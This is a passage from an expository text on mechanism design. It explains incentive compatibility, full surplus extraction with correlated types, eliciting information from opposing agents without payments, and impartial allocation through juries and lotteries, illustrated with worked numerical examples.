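E[q_i(θ_i, θ_-i) | θ_i] ≥ E[q_i(θ_i′, θ_-i) | θ_i] for all types θ_i and θ_i′.

The left side is the chance of winning that an agent of type θ_i expects if it reports honestly, and the right side is the chance it expects if it reports θ_i′ instead. An honest agent may later find that lying would have been better, as long as it could not have expected this beforehand.

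When types correlate, agents of different types hold different beliefs about the others. A farmer whose field has flooded thinks the neighbour's field has probably flooded too. Economists have known since the 1980s that a principal who can use payments can use these differences in belief to get honest reports at no cost. Without payments, the same differences can make honest reports impossible to get.

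### Side bets on what other people know

Myerson gives a small example in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981). Two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 100, and each thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has the same value. The seller would like to charge 100 to a bidder who values the object at 100. But suppose that when both bidders claim the low value, the seller tosses a coin to pick the buyer and charges 10. A bidder with the high value could then claim the low one, and would gain 90 if the other bidder's value is 10 and the liar wins the toss. The lie is worth 1/3 × 1/2 × 90 = 15 on average.

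The seller can cancel this gain by making anyone who claims 10 accept a bet in which they pay 30 if the other bidder claims 100 and receive 15 if the other claims 10.

| Bidder's true value | Chance that the other's value is 10 | What the bet is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/3 | 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 30 = 0 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 30 = −15 |

On average, the bet costs an honest bidder nothing and a liar exactly what the lie would have gained. The seller can therefore always sell to the bidder with the highest value at that full value, for an average of 70, as much as a seller who knew both values could earn. If the seller may never pay a bidder, the highest possible average is 66⅔. Myerson notes that this auction has a second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim 10, though other optimal auctions avoid it.

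In *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985) and *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean worked out when such bets exist. Their main condition concerns a table with one row for each of an agent's types, listing the probabilities that type assigns to the other agents' types. The table must have full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. Myerson's bidders meet this condition, with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3).

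The condition matters because a bet is worth the sum of its payouts, weighted by the bettor's beliefs. If one type's beliefs were the average of two other types' beliefs, any bet would be worth to that type the average of what it is worth to the other two. No bet could then be worth 0 to that type and −15 to both of the others. When types are independent, all types have the same beliefs about the others, so every bet is worth the same to everybody.

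Even a slight correlation satisfies the condition, but the bets then have to be enormous. If each of Myerson's bidders thought there was a 51 percent chance that the other had the same value, the seller would need a bet in which the bidder pays about 562 or receives about 540, for an object worth at most 100. The economist Kushnir notes that full extraction assumes bidders who don't mind risk, can bear unlimited losses, do not collude and have no competing seller to turn to. Few economists would recommend such an auction, but the result shows how much a principal with money to stake can learn from correlated information. A funder who can stake only the grant cannot offer bets this large.

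### Two agents who want opposite things

In *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions*, Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2026) study a principal who must choose between two options, L and R. Agent 1 wants L and agent 2 wants R, whatever they know about the merits. For example, the agents could be two applicants for a grant that must go to one of them, where L means giving it to agent 1. Each agent's type is a private signal about which option is better for the principal, and the two types may be correlated in any way.

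With two such agents, an impartial rule must ignore both reports. Kattwinkel and colleagues weaken the requirement, so that honesty need only be a best reply for each agent when the other is honest. Let x(θ_1, θ_2) be the chance that the principal chooses L. They prove that honesty is a best reply for both agents if and only if each agent expects the same chance of L, x̄, whatever its type and whatever it reports.

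Their proof treats the rule as a zero-sum game in which agent 1 picks a report to raise the chance of L and agent 2 picks one to lower it. Honest reporting is a correlated equilibrium of this game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of recommended moves and tells each player only their own, and neither player expects to gain by disobeying. Here each agent's type serves as the recommendation.

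Let x̄ be the average chance of L when both agents are honest. Suppose that agent 1 ignores its type and reports one at random, using the frequencies with which its types occur. This can't raise the chance of L above x̄, because honesty is a best reply. If agent 2 does the same thing instead, the chance can't fall below x̄. Both deviations break any link between the two reports and leave the frequency of each report unchanged, so they give the same chance of L, which must be exactly x̄. No misreport can help any type, so if one hurt some type, agent 1's random report would push the chance of L below x̄. Every type is therefore indifferent between all its reports.

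It remains to show that all types expect the same chance of L. Take any type a of agent 1 and any type b of agent 2. If a reports at random according to b's beliefs about agent 1, and b reports at random according to a's beliefs about agent 2, then both expect the same chance, because both average x over one independent draw from each set of beliefs. A random report is as good as an honest one, so a and b also expect the same chance when they are honest. This holds for every a and b, so every type expects x̄.

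### Why correlation hurts without payments

Suppose that each agent has one of two signals, −1 or 1, with these joint probabilities:

| | Agent 2 has −1 | Agent 2 has 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 has −1 | 0.25 − ε | 0.25 + ε |
| Agent 1 has 1 | 0.25 + ε | 0.25 − ε |

If ε = 0, the signals are independent, and the principal can use the rule "choose L if the reported signals match". Each agent thinks the other is equally likely to report −1 or 1, so the probability of L is one half whatever the agent reports, and neither has a reason to lie.

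If ε is positive, an agent with signal 1 believes the other agent has signal −1 with probability 1/2 + 2ε. Agent 1 wants the reports to match, so it reports −1. With ε = 0.05, the lie raises agent 1's expected chance of L from 40 to 60 percent. If ε is negative, the signals tend to match, and agent 2 lies instead.

A cleverer rule does not help. Fix any report by agent 1, and suppose that the principal then chooses L with chance a if agent 2 reports −1 and with chance b if agent 2 reports 1. Both types of agent 1 must expect x̄ from this report:

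(1/2 + 2ε)a + (1/2 − 2ε)b = x̄ for the type with signal 1, and

(1/2 − 2ε)a + (1/2 + 2ε)b = x̄ for the type with signal −1.

Subtracting one line from the other gives 4ε(a − b) = 0, so unless ε is 0, a and b must both equal x̄. The same holds for agent 1's other report, so the principal has to choose L with the same chance whatever the agents report.

Kattwinkel and colleagues show that a principal without payments cannot use any report whenever the joint distribution of types has full rank, the same condition that lets a seller with side bets extract the full surplus. Myerson's bidders have this table of probabilities, with ε = −1/12. If two grant applicants had the same beliefs as these bidders, the funder could do just as well by choosing between them at random.

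The two results differ because a seller can take 30 from one bidder without giving it to the other, while a principal who must choose between L and R can penalise agent 1 only by making agent 2 better off. Agent 2 then has a reason to get agent 1 penalised.

More limited correlation also narrows what the principal can do. Any rule that keeps two agents honest when their types are correlated would also keep them honest if the types were independent and each type were as common as before, but the reverse is often false. A third agent makes a difference because a chance of winning that one agent loses can then go to someone who did not cause the loss. Kattwinkel and colleagues expect that with a third agent the principal could use correlation to cross-check reports, much as Crémer and McLean do, but with chances of winning instead of money. They do not expect anyone to find an economically meaningful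 description of the best such rules.

### What independent information can achieve

Two agents can reveal a surprising amount of information even when their types are independent. Suppose that agent 1 privately knows the quality of option L and agent 2 that of option R. Each quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The principal gets 1 for choosing the better option and −1 for choosing the worse one, so the average payoff is 0 from a blind choice and 1 from a fully informed one.

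Under the best rule, each agent states how strong its case is, and the principal sides with the stronger case unless the two differ by more than one half, when it sides with the weaker. An agent who claims 0.8 wins if the other's case lies between 0.3 and 0.8. An agent who claims 0.3 wins if the other's case is below 0.3 or above 0.8. The winning range has a total length of 0.5 in both examples, and every other claim also wins half the time, so an agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

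The gap is at most one half in 75 percent of cases, so the principal chooses correctly 75 percent of the time. The average payoff is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, or half the value of full information.

A principal who uses this rule has to choose the worse option exactly when the difference is most obvious. A foundation that funded a proposal rated 0.1 over one rated 0.9 would have trouble justifying the choice. Kattwinkel and colleagues point out that some laws impose commitments of this kind. Under European competition law, the first cartel member to confess receives full immunity from fines, even if investigators find that it instigated the cartel. Alternatively, an intermediary could collect the reports and pass on only a recommendation. The principal would follow it, knowing that it is right three times in four. Even without an intermediary or a commitment, there is an equilibrium worth 3/16 to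 the principal in which each agent sends one of two coded messages.

Kattwinkel and colleagues find that, as long as each agent still prefers its own side, making the agents care a little about the right decision never makes useful communication possible where it was impossible before, and can prevent it. The rule requires some wrong choices, and an agent who shares some of the principal's loss may lie to stop one of them.

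### Two departments and one budget

Let v(θ_1, θ_2) be how much better L is than R for the principal. This payoff is additive if v = v_1(θ_1) + v_2(θ_2), so that the effect of agent 1's information on v does not depend on agent 2's. Kattwinkel and colleagues show that when types are independent and the principal is initially undecided, some rule beats a coin toss if and only if the payoff is not additive.

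The principal gains nothing from the agents' reports when its payoff from L is additive, meaning v = v_1 + v_2 with each term depending on only one agent's type. Each agent must expect the same chance of L, x̄, whatever its type, so the average of x · v_1 is x̄ times the average of v_1, and likewise for v_2. The principal therefore gets x̄ times the average of v, which it could also get by choosing L with chance x̄ without asking the agents anything.

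One application Kattwinkel and colleagues have in mind is competition between departments. Suppose two departments want the same budget, and each knows whether its own project would return €10 million or nothing. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the two projects' returns are independent. If head office wants the highest return, v is one project's return minus the other's, so it is additive. A coin toss brings in €5 million on average, and no honest rule does better, although a fully informed head office would average €7.5 million.

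Now suppose instead that the production department wants new machines and the sales department wants more staff. Production knows whether a trial of the machines succeeded, and sales knows whether the firm's largest customer will renew its contract. Each is as likely as not, and the two are independent. The machines return €10 million if the trial succeeded and the customer renews, and nothing otherwise. The staff return €2.5 million in any case. On average, then, both are worth €2.5 million. The best rule that keeps both departments honest is to buy the machines when the two reports are both good or both bad:

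| Trial | Customer | Better choice | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Renews | Machines | Machines |
| Succeeded | Leaves | Staff | Staff |
| Failed | Renews | Staff | Staff |
| Failed | Leaves | Staff | Machines |

Each department has a one-half chance of getting the budget, whatever it reports. The rule returns €3.75 million on average, compared with €2.5 million for a coin toss and about €4.4 million with full information. To keep the departments honest, the firm buys machines it knows are useless in a quarter of cases.

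The proof that some rule works whenever payoffs are not additive starts by removing the additive part. For each type of each agent, the principal subtracts the average of v over the other agent's types. The remainder depends only on how the two pieces of information interact. In this example, it is +2.5 when the reports match and −2.5 when they differ. The principal then tilts the coin towards L where the remainder is positive and towards R where it is negative, adjusting the tilt so that it averages to zero for every possible report by each agent.

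The same calculation explains the strange rule for the two cases between 0 and 1. When agent 1's case is stronger by d, the remainder is 1 − 2d, which is negative when d exceeds one half. A very strong claim helps its maker so much that the principal has to handicap it. If the principal already prefers one option, consulting the agents is worthwhile only if the interaction is large enough to outweigh that preference.

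These rules require the principal to know a lot about the applicants' beliefs. If the sales department privately thought the trial had a 55 percent chance of success, it would say that the customer was leaving whether or not this was true. If everyone agreed on 55 percent, the simple matching rule would fail for the same reason, and head office would have to repair it with a lottery. An impartial rule doesn't depend on the applicants' beliefs in this way.

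### Is full rank a natural assumption?

Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2024), in *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*, prove a similar impossibility result and are more pessimistic about what it means in practice. In their main application, two election candidates have private information about which policy is best, commit to platforms and care only about winning. If candidates do not randomise and a version of full rank that also covers infinitely many types holds, voters do no better than if they always elected the same candidate regardless of the platforms, so they benefit from at most one candidate's information. A manager who chooses between two competing proposals faces the same limit.

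Kartik and colleagues consider their condition reasonable whenever both players' information concerns the same underlying state of the world. It holds for many standard statistical models, such as one where each player sees the truth plus normally distributed noise.

Kattwinkel and colleagues object to full rank because it implies that anyone who knew an agent's beliefs about the other agent could work out everything else the agent knows. This is true when agents have noisy measurements of a single number. But most real decisions depend on many separate facts, and an agent may learn some of them from sources unrelated to what the other agent knows. Two coral groups may have heard the same rumours about a research vessel, while only one knows that its own best diver is about to resign. Their types then correlate without having full rank, and a rule that uses only the independent part of what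 each knows can keep them honest.

The four authors' view seems to fit grant applicants and departments better, because they know many unrelated things. But even on that view, with two agents and two options, the principal can't use what one agent could predict about the other, and can use the rest only if it interacts in the way that additivity rules out. In auction theory, *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) disputes, on related grounds, how typical full extraction is. The answer there depends on whether people's beliefs about others reveal their own preferences.

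The impossibility also depends on the principal having no other tool. Kattwinkel and colleagues note that even a small chance of detecting lies allows useful rules when types are nearly independent.

A third option can also restore communication under full rank. Suppose head office can split the budget evenly, and each department values money in proportion to the amount. Each department is then indifferent between half the budget for certain and a coin toss for all of it. Head office may prefer one or the other, because some projects work at half scale and others don't. It can ask both departments whether half a budget would be enough, split the money if both say yes, and toss the coin otherwise. Neither department can gain by lying, however well it can predict the other's answer. In general, full rank forces the principal to give each agent the same expected payoff after every pair of reports,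 but with three or more options there may be several ways to do so. Kattwinkel and colleagues show that this helps a principal who starts out indifferent between all the options if, for some pair of types, the principal is not indifferent and its preferences match neither agent's.

### When agents are unsure that they want the good

All of these results assume that agents always want to win. Sato and Shirakawa (2025), in *Allocating Common-Value Goods*, drop this assumption and consider goods such as vaccines or donor organs, which people want only if they believe they are safe or of high quality. In their model, the good is worth 1 to everyone or −1 to everyone, with equal probability, and each person has a private belief about which it is. There is enough for everybody, and the designer wants as many people as possible to accept. If the good were simply offered to everyone, only people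 who think it is more likely than not to be valuable would take it. The designer can persuade some doubters by offering them the good only when other people's reports are favourable, because the offer is then evidence that the good is valuable.

Sato and Shirakawa work out the best rule for two people whose beliefs that the good is valuable are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person with a belief between 3/8 and 3/4 gets the good whenever the other person's belief is at least 1/4. This happens with probability 15/16 if the good is valuable and 9/16 if it isn't, so the offer is just worth accepting at a belief of 3/8, where 3/8 × 15/16 equals 5/8 × 9/16. A person with a belief above 3/4 gets the good if the two beliefs together favour it. A person with a belief below 3/8 never gets it, even when the other is so confident that both would want it if they pooled what they knew. To attract the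 most doubtful people, the rule would have to offer them the good only on very strong evidence, and more optimistic people would then pretend to be doubtful to get the good only when it was almost certainly valuable.

The designer cannot use the bets of Crémer and McLean here, because each person's beliefs about the other are a weighted average of the beliefs of someone certain that the good is valuable and someone certain that it is not. The designer can still gain by imposing a burden, such as waiting time, when the other person's report is favourable. Optimists expect to bear this burden more often than doubters do, so they are less tempted to pose as doubters, and the designer no longer has to exclude the doubters.

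## Juries, and a three-person example in which they fall short

An impartial rule can't both give an agent the good and use what that agent knows. The simplest response is to decide in advance which of the two is possible for each agent. In a jury mechanism, the principal divides the agents into jurors and candidates before anyone reports, then uses only the jurors' reports to decide which candidate, if any, gets the good.

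A mechanism is a jury mechanism if q_i(θ) = 0 at every θ for each agent i whose report can affect the outcome. Any such mechanism is impartial, because a juror never receives the good, whatever it reports, and a candidate's report has no effect. Given a jury J, the principal does best by giving the good to the candidate k with the highest E[u_k | θ_J], the expected value given the jurors' reports, and keeping it if none of these values is positive.

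Niemeyer and Preusser note that many real review procedures resemble this. One example is the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research. Its *Work Programme 2027* (ERC 2026) defines a panel as a committee of independent external experts. *Essential guidance for ERC Panel Members* (ERC 2025) requires anyone who helped prepare a proposal assigned to their own panel to leave that panel. The funder loses nothing by using a panel of outsiders who would never have applied. The loss arises in fields like deep-sea corals, where every juror means one fewer applicant and the remaining applicants' knowledge goes unused.

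For the four applicants in a line, the best jury is every other applicant, say 2 and 4. The jurors then include both of applicant 3's neighbours and applicant 1's only neighbour. The funder picks applicant 3 if both jurors call its proposal strong. This happens 34 percent of the time, and the pick is worth 0.88. Otherwise, the funder picks applicant 1 if applicant 2 calls applicant 1's proposal strong. This happens half the time, and the pick is worth 0.60. The average is 0.34 × 0.88 + 0.66 × 0.5 × 0.60, or about 0.50, while no impartial rule can average more than 0.69.

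Juries also allow a principal to treat reports equally. When the good must be given away, an impartial rule that counts everybody's report alike has to ignore them all. In their 2023 paper, Niemeyer and Preusser relax the requirement. If agents i and j can both affect agent k's chance, swapping their reports must leave that chance unchanged, but some agents may have no influence on k. They prove that the only impartial rules without lotteries that meet this condition are juries in which all jurors count equally. A funder that wants equal votes, no lottery and no reason for applicants to lie therefore has to use a jury, even though jurors cannot receive the good.

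### When no other impartial rule does better

In their first theorem, Niemeyer and Preusser show that some jury is always optimal among impartial rules if there are two agents and the principal may withhold the good, or if there are at most three agents and the principal must give the good away. With more agents in either case, some environments have an impartial rule that beats every jury.

Holzman and Moulin had already shown that only juries are possible with three agents if the rule uses no lottery. The theorem adds that lotteries don't help either, which can be shown directly. Suppose that there are three agents, the good must go to one of them, and agent 1 changes its report. Agent 1's own chance stays the same, so whatever chance agent 2 gains, agent 3 loses. Neither agent's change in probability can depend on its own report, and the two changes are equal in size, so they depend on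 neither report. Agent 1 can therefore move probability between the other two, but a given change of report always moves the same amount.

Let r_1 be the most that agent 1 can move, and define r_2 and r_3 in the same way. Starting from any set of reports, the amounts that agent 1 could still take from agent 2 and from agent 3 add up to r_1, and the same holds for the other two agents. The three agents' lowest possible chances therefore add up to 1 − r_1 − r_2 − r_3. Chances can't be negative, so r_1 + r_2 + r_3 is at most 1.

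Every impartial rule for three agents is thus equivalent to a lottery over juries. With probability r_1, agent 1 is the only juror and divides the probability of winning between agents 2 and 3. Agents 2 and 3 are the only juror with probabilities r_2 and r_3, and with the remaining probability the reports don't matter. The principal's payoff is the average of the payoffs from these juries, weighted by their probabilities, so the principal can do at least as well by always using the best one.

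The first step of the argument fails with four agents, because agent 2's gain may come from agent 3 after some reports and from agent 4 after others, so the amount need not be fixed.

The option to withhold the good has the same effect as an extra agent who is worth 0 and whose report the principal ignores. The proof for three agents therefore covers two real agents with the option to withhold. Three real agents with that option are like four agents, for whom juries can fail.

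The four-agent table from Holzman and Moulin gives a rule of this kind. Let D always say no, and let "D wins" mean that the principal keeps the good. The rule for the remaining three is then short:

- A wins if B says yes and C says no.
- B wins if C says yes and A says no.
- C wins if A says yes and B says no.

No two of these conditions can hold at once, and no agent's answer affects their own chance of being picked. Suppose the three agents never all agree, and the six remaining sets of answers are equally likely. Suppose also that the agent the rule picks always has a value of 1 and the other two have a value of 0. The rule is then worth 1. The best jury asks one agent and picks the right winner two times in three, so it is worth 2/3.

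### Nine sets of types

This rule needs no lottery. Niemeyer and Preusser give another example in which a lottery does better than any rule without one. Three agents have three possible types each, and nine of the 27 combinations occur, each with probability 1/9. At each of the nine, exactly two agents have peer value 1. In the version below, the types are A, B and C, and the remaining agent has peer value 0.

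| Row | Agent 1's type | Agent 2's type | Agent 3's type | Agents worth choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | B | A | A | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | B | B | A | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | C | B | B | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | C | C | B | 2 and 3 |
| 7 | C | C | C | 1 and 3 |
| 8 | A | C | C | 1 and 2 |
| 9 | A | A | C | 2 and 3 |

Three conditions determine the last column. Agent 1 is worth choosing when agents 2 and 3 have the same type, and agent 3 is worth choosing when agents 1 and 2 have the same type. Agent 2 is worth choosing when agent 1's type is the letter after agent 3's, with A coming after C. Each agent's merit depends on the combination of the other two agents' types, and either type alone gives no information about it.

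No jury in this example is worth more than 2/3, which the principal can get without asking anyone. Agent 1 is worth choosing in six of the nine rows, so always picking agent 1 gives that value. Suppose instead that agent 1 is the only juror and reports A. The true row is then 1, 8 or 9. Agent 2 is worth choosing in two of these rows and agent 3 in two, so the principal is still right only two times in three. The same is true for every other report, and if either of the other agents is the juror. With two jurors, the principal knows whether the one remaining candidate is worth choosing, but that candidate is worth choosing in only six rows.

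An impartial rule without lotteries can do better. Suppose that the principal gives the good to agent 1 in row 1. Agents 2 and 3 have the same types in row 2, so agent 1 must win there too. In general, each row differs from the next in only one agent's type, and that agent is worth choosing in both. The same is true of row 9 and row 1. The principal therefore has nine useful commitments to choose from, and each covers two neighbouring rows:

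| Rows covered | Winner |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Agent 1 |
| 2 and 3 | Agent 2 |
| 3 and 4 | Agent 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Agent 1 |
| 5 and 6 | Agent 2 |
| 6 and 7 | Agent 3 |
| 7 and 8 | Agent 1 |
| 8 and 9 | Agent 2 |
| 9 and 1 | Agent 3 |

Neighbouring commitments clash because they promise the good to different agents in the row they share. The nine commitments form a ring, so the principal can keep at most four without keeping two neighbours. Four commitments cover eight rows, so the best rule without lotteries is worth 8/9. For example, if the principal keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh commitments, row 9 is left over. Agents 2 and 3 are both worth choosing there, but the principal can't pick either, because agent 2 would then also have to win in row 8, and agent 3 in row 1, and both rows are already promised to agent 1.

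The principal can solve this problem with a coin flip, giving each agent a one-half chance of receiving the good whenever that agent's condition holds. Each condition depends only on the other two agents' types, so the rule is impartial. Exactly two conditions hold in every row, so the chances add up to 1 and the good always goes to somebody worth choosing. The rule is therefore worth 1, the most any rule could achieve. The principal has to toss the coin after hearing the reports. Choosing at random beforehand among the rules without lotteries would be worth at most 8/9, since none of those rules is worth more.

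Under this rule, the principal never keeps the good if everyone is honest, but it must be able to keep it if someone lies. Suppose the true types are those in row 1 and agent 1 falsely reports C. Agent 1 still has a one-half chance. Agent 3 loses its chance because the reports of agents 1 and 2 no longer match, and agent 2 doesn't gain one, so half the time nobody gets the good. If the principal always had to give the good away, the first theorem would apply and no impartial rule would be worth more than 2/3, which is 1/3 less than this rule is worth.

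### Does a larger group help?

Niemeyer and Preusser extend the example to larger groups, in which juries still earn 2/3 or less. The simplest way is to add agents who know nothing and are worth nothing, but juries can also fall short when every agent could be worth choosing. Suppose sixty applicants work in twenty subfields of three. Each year some public event, such as the discovery of a new reef, makes one subfield worth funding and puts its three applicants in the position shown in the table. The other 57 know nothing about how those three applicants' types fit together. Even if the funder waits for the event before choosing its jury, it gets only 2/3, compared with 1 from the coin flip.

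In other large groups, juries do very well. If the line of applicants grows from four to forty and every other applicant is a juror, nineteen candidates have two jurors as neighbours. Each has a 34 percent chance that both jurors call its proposal strong, so the probability that this happens to none of them is less than one in 2,000. The jury is then worth almost 0.88, the most the funder can expect from a candidate with two favourable reports. It does well because the long line has many good candidates and the funder needs only one. In the sixty-person example, only three applicants can be worth funding in any year, and only those three know anything about one another's merits.

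### Interchangeable agents

Niemeyer and Preusser also identify a broad class of large groups in which juries are nearly optimal. Their Theorem 7 concerns agents who are interchangeable, either as sources of information or as recipients. Agents are interchangeable as sources if, for any agent k, all other agents' reports about k are equally informative. They are interchangeable as recipients if other agents' information bears on the value of choosing each agent in the same way.

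The proof doubles the number of agents. Suppose q is any impartial rule for n agents, and n more agents join. If agents are interchangeable as sources, the principal can make the newcomers jurors and the original agents candidates. Each newcomer stands in for one original agent, and the principal applies q to the newcomers' reports. Original agent i then wins with probability q_i, calculated from the reports of all the newcomers except the one standing in for i. Those reports are as informative about u_i as the original ones were, so agent i contributes as much to the principal's payoff as before. The probabilities still sum to at most 1 because q assigns them all from one set of reports.

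This step requires impartiality. If agent i's own report affected its chance, the stand-in would need to know what agent i knows about itself. Under an impartial rule, that information never helps agent i, so a stand-in can replace agent i without loss.

If agents are interchangeable as recipients, the original agents instead become the jurors, and each newcomer gets the chance that the old rule would have given the agent it replaces.

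Let V_n be the value of the best impartial rule for n agents and J_n the value of the best jury. The proof shows that V_n ≤ J_2n, so the best jury drawn from twelve interchangeable coral groups does at least as well as any impartial rule for six of them. V_n can't fall as n grows, because the principal can ignore newcomers, and it can't exceed 1. It therefore converges, and the gap between V_n and V_2n shrinks to zero. J_2n lies between V_n and V_2n, so the gap between the best jury and the best impartial rule also shrinks to zero.

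Doubling the group often adds far more agents than the principal needs. In an example from the 2023 paper by Niemeyer and Preusser, the value of choosing an agent depends on something everybody knows and something only that agent knows, which is unrelated to anything about the others. Suppose an aid agency can repair one village's harbour after a storm. Every village knows the storm's path, but only the village itself knows the state of its sea wall. Under an impartial rule, what a village reports about its wall can't affect whether it is chosen, and it is irrelevant to the other villages' claims. The agency can therefore match any impartial rule by adding one village to the group and making it the only juror.

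This jury is as good as any impartial rule, but the agency may still choose badly. It never learns which sea walls are about to collapse, although that could matter more than the storm's path. Theorem 7 compares juries with other impartial rules, and all of them may fall well short of what the agency could achieve with honest and complete reports.

The result also depends on what the principal wants. Suppose it has no prior beliefs and wants to guarantee that the winner receives, on average, some fraction of the highest number of nominations. Randomly splitting the applicants into jurors and candidates guarantees a quarter. Fischer and Klimm's mechanism in *Optimal Impartial Selection* guarantees one half, which is the best possible.

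### Which case is more realistic?

Large classes in which students mark one another's essays probably come close to having interchangeable sources, because most students can judge an essay about equally well. The same may be true of a broad fellowship scheme with hundreds of applicants of similar training. Interchangeable recipients are plausible when it matters which place gets help but not which person there gets it. For instance, farmers may know which of two valleys has flooded, while any farm in the flooded valley would be an equally good choice. Farms in this example are interchangeable only within a valley, but the proof still works if each original farm has a newcomer from the same valley to take its place.

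The nine-row example is closer to the situation of a firm with a few divisions whose projects depend on one another's plans. If one division's software is useful only when two others run compatible systems, head office needs to hear from both, but both may have their own projects that deserve the budget. Small research fields can have the same problem, since the two or three groups able to judge a proposal may be the applicant's strongest rivals.

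Among small businesses in Amravati, the people reputed to be the best judges were no better than their neighbours, which suggests that people were roughly interchangeable as sources, but each extra opinion still helped. In a group of five, a jury of two would have left three candidates with two opinions each, and a jury of four would have left only one candidate. In groups that small, using a jury means giving up useful opinions or a large share of the candidates, even when judges are interchangeable.

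## Why the best rules use lotteries and are hard to find

The nine commitments in the three-agent example formed a ring, and a rule without lotteries could keep only four of them. Niemeyer and Preusser represent all the commitments a principal could make as a network, called the feasibility graph, and use it to work out when lotteries help and how hard it is to find the best rule.

### Promises that clash

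Choosing an impartial rule without lotteries amounts to choosing a set of promises of the form "agent i wins whenever the others report θ_-i". The feasibility graph has one vertex for each possible promise. An edge joins two promises if they are for different agents and some combination of reports would require the principal to keep both.

In the line of four applicants, the two at the ends have two types each and the two in the middle have four, so there are 64 possible sets of reports and 96 promises. One promise might give applicant 2 the grant if applicant 1 calls applicant 2's proposal strong, applicant 3 calls both neighbours' proposals strong, and applicant 4 calls applicant 3's proposal weak. The promise holds for all four reports that applicant 2 could make. For each report, it clashes with one promise to each of the other three applicants, so it has twelve clashes.

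With three agents, we can picture the graph as rods in a box. The box is divided into cells, one for each set of reports. Agent 1's report gives the position along the length of the box, agent 2's the position across it, and agent 3's the height. A promise to agent 1 is a rod that runs the whole length of the box, because the promise holds whatever agent 1 reports. Promises to agent 2 run across the box, and promises to agent 3 run upwards. Two promises clash if their rods pass through the same cell.

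A deterministic impartial rule is then a choice of rods that never cross. In graph terms, it is a stable set, which is a set of vertices with no two joined. A randomised impartial rule gives each promise a chance between 0 and 1, and in every cell the chances of the promises that meet there add up to at most 1. This is a fractional stable set. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that both correspondences are exact. Each promise has a weight, which is the probability that the others make the reports it specifies, times the agent's peer value at those reports. The best deterministic rule is the stable set with the largest total weight.

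In the line of four, where the best jury is worth 0.50, the funder can build a better rule by adding promises that don't clash with those it has already made:

- Applicant 2 wins if both neighbours call its proposal strong.
- Applicant 3 wins if both neighbours call its proposal strong and applicant 1 calls applicant 2's weak.
- Applicant 1 wins if applicant 2 calls its proposal strong and applicant 3 calls applicant 2's weak, unless both of applicant 3's neighbours call applicant 3's proposal strong.
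- Applicant 4 wins if applicant 3 calls its proposal strong and none of the other three could win, whatever applicant 4 reports.

No applicant's own report affects its own chance, and no two applicants can win at once.

| Winner | Probability | Peer value | Contribution to the funder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 2 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Applicant 3 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Applicant 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
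| Applicant 4 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

The total is 0.62, against a ceiling of 0.69. Every applicant can win, and the rule uses every applicant's report. But the total depends on the order in which the funder adds promises. If applicant 1 takes precedence over applicant 3, the same procedure gives 0.61, so adding promises one at a time doesn't reliably lead to the best rule.

### A ring of seven promises

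Suppose that agent 1 has three possible types, A, B and C, while agents 2 and 3 can each say only yes or no. There are twelve sets of reports and sixteen promises, seven of which form a ring:

| | Promise | Reports of agents 1, 2 and 3 at which it clashes with the next promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 wins if 2 says no and 3 says no | B, no, no |
| 2 | Agent 2 wins if 1 says B and 3 says no | B, yes, no |
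| 3 | Agent 1 wins if 2 says yes and 3 says no | C, yes, no |
| 4 | Agent 3 wins if 1 says C and 2 says yes | C, yes, yes |
| 5 | Agent 1 wins if 2 says yes and 3 says yes | A, yes, yes |
| 6 | Agent 2 wins if 1 says A and 3 says yes | A, no, yes |
| 7 | Agent 3 wins if 1 says A and 2 says no | A, no, no (with promise 1) |

If each of the seven promises is worth 1, a deterministic rule gets at most 3, because a fourth promise would conflict with one already made. A rule that keeps each promise with probability one half gets 3.5. This is allowed because no more than two promises apply to any one set of reports, so their probabilities never add up to more than 1.

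Suppose that the seven sets of reports in the last column are equally likely and the other five never occur. Agents have a peer value of 1 where they are named in one of the seven promises and 0 elsewhere. The best deterministic rule then gives the principal an expected payoff of 6/7, which the principal can also get by always choosing agent 1. The coin-flip rule always picks an agent with a peer value of 1, so its expected payoff is 1.

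A ring with an even number of promises gives no such advantage. With six, a deterministic rule can already keep half of them by keeping every other one. Three promises that all clash with one another do not help either, because all three always apply at a single set of reports, where their chances can add up to at most 1.

### Why the principal must toss the coin after the reports

In the nine-row example, drawing one of several deterministic rules beforehand can't match the coin-flip rule, because each of them is worth less. More generally, an impartial rule is extreme if no lottery between two different impartial rules gives every agent the same chances at every set of reports. The impartial rules form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the extreme rules are its corners. Any impartial rule is a lottery over corners, and the principal's payoff from a lottery is the average of the payoffs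 from the rules in it, so at least one corner is as good as any other impartial rule. Niemeyer and Preusser add that every corner is the only best rule in some environment, so nobody can discard a corner without knowing the environment.

Every deterministic impartial rule is extreme, and so is the coin-flip rule. Suppose that some lottery between impartial rules P and Q gave the same chances as the coin-flip rule. Then neither P nor Q could keep a promise that the coin-flip rule never keeps. At each of the seven clashes, the coin-flip rule's chances add up to 1. The sums for P and Q can't exceed 1, so they must also equal 1. If P keeps promise 1 with chance x, it must keep promise 2 with chance 1 − x, promise 3 with chance x, and so on round to promise 7, which it keeps with chance x. But promises 7 and 1 also clash, so x + x = 1 and x = 1/2. P is therefore the coin-flip rule, and by the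 same argument so is Q. In a ring of six, the last promise would have chance 1 − x, so x could be anything from 0 to 1.

### When lotteries are needed

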